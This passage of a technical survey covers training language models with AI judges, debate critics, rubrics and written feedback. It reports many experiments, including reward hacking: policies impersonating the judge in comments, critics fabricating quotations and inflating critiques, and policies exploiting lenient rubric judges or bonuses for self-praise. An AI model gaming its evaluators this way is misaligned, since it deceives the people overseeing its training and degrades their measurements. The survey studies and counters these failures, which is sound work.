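| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. The gain of about two points is small, and the figures come from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

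Debate's stability after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without true answers, a developer could not tell when to stop the judge-only run and would probably continue past its peak. The two-point difference is measured against that run at its peak, so it understates debate's practical benefit.

Without a critic, the policy learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments within its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the policy's steps. With a critic, the policy still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks.

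Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain why debate worked. One plausible reason is that the critic gains whatever reward the solver loses, so it learns to point out the solver's tricks, and they stop working. This fits their finding that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, even though this might also seem to make the judge's task easier.

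Their smaller runs suggest why an unassisted judge is so easy to exploit. When they cut the training set to a fifth, what the model learned from true answers generalized much less well to new problems, but what it learned about convincing the judge was less affected. This may be because a mathematical skill helps only on problems where it applies, while a comment that fools the judge on one problem may fool it on nearly all of them. Even a few exploitable prompts could therefore spoil a large training run.

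### Why the critiques needed a word limit

The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. The solver has nothing to learn from when the critic always wins. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed in these runs.

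Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and gave similar peak accuracy. The limits applied only to what the judge saw, so the critic could still think at length in private. Even with these limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned the same aggressive habits as a version told to attack, because it was rewarded only when a solution was rejected.

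Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a critic that lies, because users see only the solver's first answer and never the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. However, some real errors can't be explained within the 150-word limit. Pointing out a misplaced sign in a calculation takes one sentence, but showing that a research plan tests the wrong hypothesis could take a page.

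The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The policy then hacked the judge faster. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

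### When a critic makes a judge more accurate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the judge's verdicts without training any model. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In one condition, the strong model also argued for its answer. In the other, a critic joined the discussion and could either agree or disagree. The measure of the judge's accuracy gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers:

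| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the judge could solve itself | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |

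A judge did not need to be good at the task to benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but benefited as much as a judge that solved 65% of its problems. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often after receiving the critic's feedback.

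Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake. More rounds of argument added nothing, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026 with a mathematics test, that a judge must be above some threshold of capability for debate to help. Kenton and colleagues found that their weakened judge gained more from extra debate, which seems to point the other way. But they weakened a fairly capable model by restricting how much it could think and write, whereas Qwen3-4B, the judge in the first paper, is a small model. Five pairings are also too few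 to establish a threshold.

A critic may help a judge at first but stop helping as training continues. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on a similar game, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge. The solver became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically.

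The solver can improve even when the critic often misleads the judge. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favours them.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the results. The concurrent experiment used easier problems, most of which its policy could already solve, and the researchers restricted the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Its models were less capable, and its critic had no limit as tight as 150 words. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems, but in their own runs without word limits the critic also ended up hacking the judge, so the word limit seems at least as important.

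### Criticism and judgements that a tool can check

These critics earn a reward for persuading the judge, whether or not the flaw they describe is real. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the critic only for real flaws. The critic reads an output and names one specific, probable flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external tool then checks the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

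One check can replace many because an output is fully correct only if it meets every criterion. If R(c) is 1 when the output meets criterion c and 0 when it does not, then

reward for a fully correct output = lowest value of R(c) over all criteria c.

A perfect critic would always pick a failed criterion if there was one, so checking only that criterion would be as good as checking them all. If a biography contains 27 facts and three are false, checking one at random finds an error only 11% of the time. A critic that has learned where such biographies usually go wrong will find one much more often, and it keeps learning as the policy's mistakes change.

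Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and checked the facts against Wikipedia:

| Training method | Share of facts that were correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | – |
| Reward model | 72% | – |
| Check every fact | 87% | 439,000 |
| Check the critic's one choice | 89% | 77,000 |

The method also gave the best average results in a programming comparison, with only 9% of the training data. The critic in that comparison proposed test cases. The method cannot replace a judge of stories or research plans, because no tool can confirm that an ending is dull. It could still check parts of a plan, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether the sample is large enough to detect the expected effect.

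A judge can use tools directly in the same way. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that decides which requirements a program can test, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes Python code to test them. It judges qualities such as vividness by reading the answer. Its score is the number of strict requirements the answer meets, plus a fraction below 1 for quality. A story that breaks the word limit therefore cannot make up for it with vivid prose. Other judges search the web for evidence.

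The tools prevent one simple way of cheating, because a program that counts words is unaffected by an answer's claim to have followed the instructions. Liu and Wang also trained a policy against another judge that only read the answers. That policy learned to make such claims, and it ended up following checkable instructions less well than before training.

Elasky and colleagues report that in earlier work, including a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, model-written critiques also helped human graders find flaws in summaries and code. The critic models sometimes reported problems that did not exist, so a grader who trusted them completely would reject good work.

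### Repairing the demonstrations

McAleese and colleagues also found errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless. If such errors are common, a policy learns bad habits from its demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then has to correct them using unreliable comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether unreliable comparisons can do this. A small model wrote demonstrations for a larger one, and another small model compared the larger model's answers. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

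Fine-tuning on the faulty demonstrations worked fairly well, and the larger model surpassed its supervisor, as Burns and colleagues would have predicted. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons brought little or no improvement. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the larger model over-optimised and got worse. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the demonstrations. DPO did work when the researchers replaced the unreliable comparisons with perfect ones.

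Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Fine-tune the large model on the current demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative to each demonstration.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor which of the two is better, and keep that one.
4. Fine-tune a new model on the revised collection, and repeat.

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, 70% of the alternatives are correct, and when only one of the two is correct, the supervisor picks it 65% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both are correct in 42% of cases, only the demonstration in 18%, and only the alternative in 28%. The revised collection is then 42 + 0.65 × (18 + 28), or about 72%, correct. This is better than either source, even with such a weak supervisor, so the next model starts from better data.

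A wrong choice also does limited harm, because it puts one bad example into a large collection. The supervisor chooses among ordinary attempts by a model that was never trained to please it, so few of them should be the kind it overrates most. Repeated rounds could still build up a consistent bias, for example if the supervisor always chose the longer answer.

Refinement did better than DPO in all four settings with model supervisors. Ye and colleagues then paid people to write and compare answers under time pressure, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the results. Refinement again did better than DPO. They did not test it against reinforcement learning with a live judge or a critic. The method needs a demonstration for every prompt, but the demonstrations can be rough, and rough ones cost much less than an expert's best work.

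## What richer feedback requires, from single scores to rubrics

Iterative label refinement uses only one fact about each pair of outputs, namely which one the supervisor preferred. A supervisor who has read two research plans closely knows much more than that, and could report it as a score or as a list of the requirements each plan meets. Information theory sets a ceiling on what each form of feedback can carry. A judgement with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

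| Form of feedback | Possible values | Most information |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, or the better of two outputs | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 9 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria | 1,024 | 10 bits |

### Why the extra bits do not all reach the policy

A judgement carries the full amount only if all its values are equally likely and the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge accepts 90% of outputs, each verdict carries 0.47 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of them. Mistakes can cost more. A yes-or-no mark that is wrong with probability e carries at most

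1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits,

which is 0.28 bits when e is 20%. Ten such marks carry at most 2.8 bits between them, less than one accurate score from 0 to 9.

Real judges err at about this rate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' marks with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive judge, disagreed with the majority on 17% of criteria for medical answers and 24% for science answers. The larger gpt-oss-120b disagreed on 8%.

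Criteria also overlap. If thorough plans tend to meet all ten criteria and careless ones tend to fail them all, the tenth mark adds little to the first nine. If all ten marks always agree, together they carry at most one bit of information.

The largest loss of information usually comes when the trainer adds up the marks. Ten equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria have only 11 possible totals, so the total carries at most 3.5 bits. A plan with no control group and a plan that ignores earlier work might both score nine out of ten, and GRPO would then treat them alike. The update gets about as much information from ten criteria as from a single score out of ten. If rubrics train better policies, it must be mainly because they make the total more accurate.

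A useful rubric needs criteria that capture what makes an output good and that the judge can apply, with weights that reflect their importance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *analytic* rubrics, which score several qualities on a scale, from *atomic* rubrics, which consist only of yes-or-no questions. A judge can answer "Does the plan include a control group?" more easily than "How sound is the design?", but a plan with a useless control group would still pass the first question.

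Using the individual marks fully would also require *credit assignment*, working out which part of the output caused each failure. Some rubrics help with this by grading each step of the reasoning separately. The experiments below grade whole answers, so the policy gets no feedback on which sentence lost marks.

### Rubrics as Rewards on one medical question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on rubrics written for each question. One of their 20,000 medical questions concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit (a measure of excess acid) of 40. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Training on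 the question works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the question and the reference answer and writes a rubric. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers turn these labels into weights.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers without seeing the rubric.
3. GPT-4o-mini decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
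4. GRPO updates the policy.

Suppose answer A notes that the acidosis is severe, applies the formula correctly and recommends all 780 at once. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
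| Shows the steps to 780, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in all | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

B gets the higher reward, so training favours the safer dose. A judge giving one overall score might have preferred A for its neat calculation, unless it could recognise the risk without the rubric. The rubric also passes on any mistake in the reference answer. If that answer gave a wrong dose, the rubric would include it as an essential criterion.

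In another version, the judge read the whole rubric but returned a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, beating a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both judges returned one number, so the rubric must have helped by making that number more accurate.

### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation. This allowed Gunjal and colleagues to compare physicians' rubrics with a model's. They trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

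| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A single rating | 23.9% |
| A single rating from a judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge added 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into criteria added another 4.2. But the policy still scored 31.9% when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, so part of the benefit must come from making the judge check specific points. The 1.1-point lead of the model's rubrics over the physicians' is too small to mean much on a test of this size.

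Criteria that fit the question did better than a fixed list of generic ones. The weights seemed to matter less. In a related test, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found model-written criteria much worse than human ones. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Several judges then tried to pick the better answer:

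| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Extra computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and revising a rubric repeatedly made almost no difference. More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria per request and 85.3% with eight.

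The models tended to miss unstated requirements. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered at best 54% of the human ones, and more than half of the models' criteria matched no human criterion.

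The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gunjal and colleagues' best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers, while the models in *RubricBench* saw only the request. Learning criteria from expert writing, as in the Meta study, also gives the model an example of good work to start from. The pairs in *RubricBench* were also chosen to mislead judges, and without a rubric several judges did worse than guessing, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs.

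Even with human criteria, the judges were wrong at least 15% of the time. Some noted that an answer failed an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer. A dull story can also meet every yes-or-no criterion, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria may miss finer differences in creative writing.

### Who applies the criteria

Even with the same rubrics, the choice of judge affects the policy. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Gunjal and colleagues' questions with five judges. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. No judge was best at everything; DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, came within 0.001 of the top score in medicine but produced the weakest science policy.

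Averaging two judges' ratings did not help. A policy trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307, between the scores from training on either alone (0.296 and 0.338). Liu, Harrington and colleagues improved on this in two ways:

- **Weighting by confidence.** They read the probability that a judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5, and calculate the mean and variance. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance).
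- **Dropping disagreements.** If the two judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold, such as 1.2 points, the output gets the group's average reward, so the policy learns nothing from it.

Suppose one judge gives a 4 with 90% probability and a 5 with 10%. Its mean is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its weight 0.92. The other gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, so its mean is 3, its variance 1 and its weight 0.5. The combined rating is 3.71, which is closer to the confident judge's mean than the plain average of 3.55 is. The means differ by 1.1, so the output stays in training.

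Using both methods with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini raised the HealthBench score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Weighting by confidence alone gave 0.330, so the gain depended on dropping the disagreements. However, the result was very sensitive to the threshold. With the other pair of judges, dropping 5% of outputs raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few outputs should hardly matter, so the lower score suggests that training runs vary a lot by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers repeated training five times, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

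A small model can serve as a judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Their judge model, Qwen3-1.7B, processes a question, an answer and one criterion but writes nothing. The probe uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. On a test set of science answers, where 1 is perfect agreement with GPT-4o's marks, the probe scored 0.835. The same model scored 0.443 when it had to write its verdict, so its activations contained information about the answers that its written verdicts did not reliably convey.

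Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's marks for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43, then used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A policy trained with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts, reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because GPT-4o also graded the final policies and only the probe had learned from GPT-4o's marks. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but they did not compare it with the policy trained with the larger judge.

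Larger probes agreed more closely with GPT-4o but trained worse policies. The probe from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.864 on the test set, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.506. The larger probes scored more answers near the limit of the scale, which left GRPO with smaller differences between scores to learn from.

### How a policy exploits a rubric

A lenient judge can reverse the result of the bicarbonate example. Answer A showed the steps to 780 but never adjusted the dose, and it noted that the acidosis was severe but not that it called for caution. If the judge counts both half-met criteria as met, A's reward rises to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, above B's 0.49, and training then favours the riskier dose.

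The most common problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments was the judge giving credit for criteria that the answer only partly met. They examined about 53,000 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29% the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. The better judge made about a seventh as many errors, and the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

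Training made these errors more common. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had started marking as met. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the stronger models rejected 39% of these new judgments at the start and 65% by the end. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

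As in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, rubrics did not make up for a weak judge. But a good judge is not enough if the rubric is incomplete. The three stronger models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 86% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when they compared the answers without them. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

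The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 9% depended on whether claims were true or the answer avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The link between the rubrics' weighting and this trend is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more negative criteria would prevent the trend. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

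*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses deliberately biased rewards to test which flaws a policy finds first. The experiments added a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, certain words, a blessing or a set format. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

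The policy exploited a feature sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, because the rubric score then reinforced the feature along with answer quality. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers and took longest to spread, but it did the most damage to the skills being trained. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

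Developers have some ways to detect such hacking without a trusted judge. In the same study, an AI agent that compared outputs from different stages of training detected the hacking in all six runs, while monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the policy made those answers without it. This difference shrank as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. With a weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. This measure can't detect problems with qualities that the rubric leaves out.

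### Rewriting rubrics during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once most answers meet most of the criteria, their scores are nearly tied, and the rubric does not penalise any new faults the policy develops. Several methods from 2026 are designed to repair or vary the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy cannot keep optimising for the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria in response to the policy's own errors. For example, it targets answers that earn credit for empty assurances, such as general safety advice, but lack the required content.

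Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, go further and train a rubric writer alongside the policy. Both are versions of the same model with separate small add-ons. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. The rubric writer earns a reward if its rubrics

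- give clearly different scores to different answers,
- cover different qualities,
- resemble the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, and
- help the policy revise its answers so that they score higher on the physicians' rubrics.

The first of these rewards keeps the rubrics demanding as the policy improves. On its own it could favour criteria that separate answers by something trivial, and the physicians' rubrics are there to prevent this. The results, as a share of the available points, were:

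| Rubrics used in training | 4B policy, hard HealthBench cases | 4B policy, other medical questions | 8B policy, hard HealthBench cases | 8B policy, other medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 34.3% | 56.5% |
| Physicians', fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| Rewritten at every step, guided by physicians' | 36.6% | 60.5% | 42.3% | 61.7% |
| Rewritten at every step, no guide | 34.0% | 41.7% | not tested | not tested |

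Rewritten rubrics guided by the physicians' rubrics did better than fixed ones in all four comparisons. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. A rival method for updating rubrics scored 8.0% on the hard HealthBench cases with the smaller policy and 37.7% with the larger one, a difference that model size alone is unlikely to explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may have gained some points by learning what that judge overrates.

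Without the physicians' rubrics as a guide, the smaller policy still improved by 10 points on HealthBench, whose conversations it had trained on, but fell 4 points below its starting score on the other medical questions. The rubric writer had probably drifted towards criteria that mainly suited the training conversations.

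## Training a model directly on written feedback

Standard reinforcement learning reduces the judge's marks to one number per output, however carefully a developer designs the rubric. Suppose a reviewer comments that a research plan gives the drug to young patients and the placebo to old ones. Anyone who read that comment would know what to change, but a policy that gets only a score of 3 out of 10 has to learn by trial and error which part of the plan lowered the score.

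An optimizer cannot use a written comment directly, because the comment doesn't specify which tokens to make more or less probable. But a language model can often write a better response with the comment in its prompt. Most methods for training on written feedback therefore train the model to respond as if the comment were in its prompt, even when it isn't. Researchers call this *self-distillation* when the same model is both teacher and student.

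### Comment, revise, imitate

The simplest method is to train a model on outputs revised in response to feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts, then wrote a comment on each summary themselves. InstructGPT used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary. The researchers used a text-comparison program to pick the revision closest in meaning to each comment, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

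Human evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the benefit of the comments is uncertain. InstructGPT did use the comments, however. Its chosen revisions incorporated at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when it revised without seeing the comment.

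A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid annotators to comment on the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. The data and human evaluations cost $40,000. Training on revisions based on these comments worked at least as well as training on summaries the annotators wrote from scratch. The best results came from combining comments with comparisons. A reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries from the comment-trained model, and evaluators preferred the chosen summaries to the annotators' own 50.8% of the time.

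The follow-up also found that choosing revisions by comparing meanings worked no better than choosing at random. When the model was asked which revision had followed the comment, its choice beat a random pick 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time. The evaluators evidently liked longer summaries, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

### Re-scoring an answer after reading the feedback

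Fine-tuning on a revision raises the probability of every word in it, including the many words that the comment did not affect. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a more precise method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no revision:

1. The policy answers a prompt, x.
2. A source outside the model supplies written feedback, f, such as the error message from running a program.
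3. The same model processes its finished answer again with the feedback in its prompt. It writes nothing, but its probabilities for each token change. In this role it is the *self-teacher*.
4. An optimizer moves the policy's original probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

This is on-policy distillation with a better-informed copy of the policy in place of a stronger teacher. The basic objective is to minimise

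loss = Σ_t KL(π(next token | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(next token | x, f, earlier tokens)).

The optimizer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise it could also reduce the loss by training the self-teacher to ignore the feedback. The advantage of a possible next token v is

A_t(v) = log π(v | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(v | x, earlier tokens).

In one example, a user asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the plus sign a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 8% after `range(1, n`, and the feedback changes these to 15% and 80%. The plus sign then gets an advantage of ln(0.15/0.90), or −1.8, and the bracket gets ln(0.80/0.08), or +2.3. Tokens that the feedback does not affect get advantages near zero. GRPO would have pushed down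 every token in the program equally, without singling out the bracket, which the policy never wrote.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from running each program, and could be an error such as a division by zero on line 73 for a particular input. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many samples. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful rewritten programs, much as Scheurer and colleagues did with summaries, reached 42.7%.

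These scores do not measure performance on new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that training and the final test used the same 131 problems, although the final test included test cases not used in training.

The error messages also explain only part of the gain. If the policy had solved a problem on another attempt, the self-teacher saw that solution too. Hübotter and colleagues varied what it saw:

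| What the self-teacher saw | Policy's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the policy's original attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the policy did about as well as with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, the self-teacher received only correct solutions, and SDPO still averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. Much of SDPO's improvement over GRPO therefore comes from giving each token its own advantage, with or without written comments.

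Written feedback should matter more when the policy has no correct solution to learn from, because GRPO then learns nothing. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and ran SDPO on one problem at a time. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for plain sampling and 35.6% when the feedback accumulated in the prompt without training. SDPO also solved one problem that neither other method solved, after 321 attempts. This is slim evidence that the model gained a new ability, but it shows how training can make progress before the first success.

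### Learning a corrected answer, or the critique itself

A programming model can still run its code and read the error messages after training, but a user who asks for a story usually wants a good one without having to critique a draft first. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore used critiques only during training and measured the quality of the model's first attempt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques written by Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger.

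They began with ordinary reinforcement learning on a two-step conversation, in which the policy answers, reads a critique and tries again. The policy got better at using critiques, but on most tasks its first attempts were hardly better than those of a policy trained without critiques. Two other methods worked better.

One trains the policy to produce the second attempt in response to the original prompt alone. The trainer decides how strongly to reinforce each second attempt by comparing it with the first ones:

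advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts.

Suppose one of four first attempts at a puzzle is right, and after the critiques all four second attempts are right. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts gives each second attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the trainer subtracted the average of the second attempts instead, as GRPO normally would, every advantage would be zero even though the critiques had corrected every wrong answer. This method still needs a score, because the score determines how much the policy learns from the better answers the critiques help it find.

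The other method trains the policy to predict the critique, c, of its own answer, y. It adds a term to the usual objective:

objective = expected reward − λ × average of [−log π(c | x, y)],

where λ sets how much the prediction counts. When every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are tied, but each attempt still has a critique to learn from. A model that can predict what a critic would object to may also learn to avoid it. Afterwards the policy can criticise and revise its own answers when no critic is available.

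| Task (first attempts) | Before training | GRPO | Learning the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, a mathematics test | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
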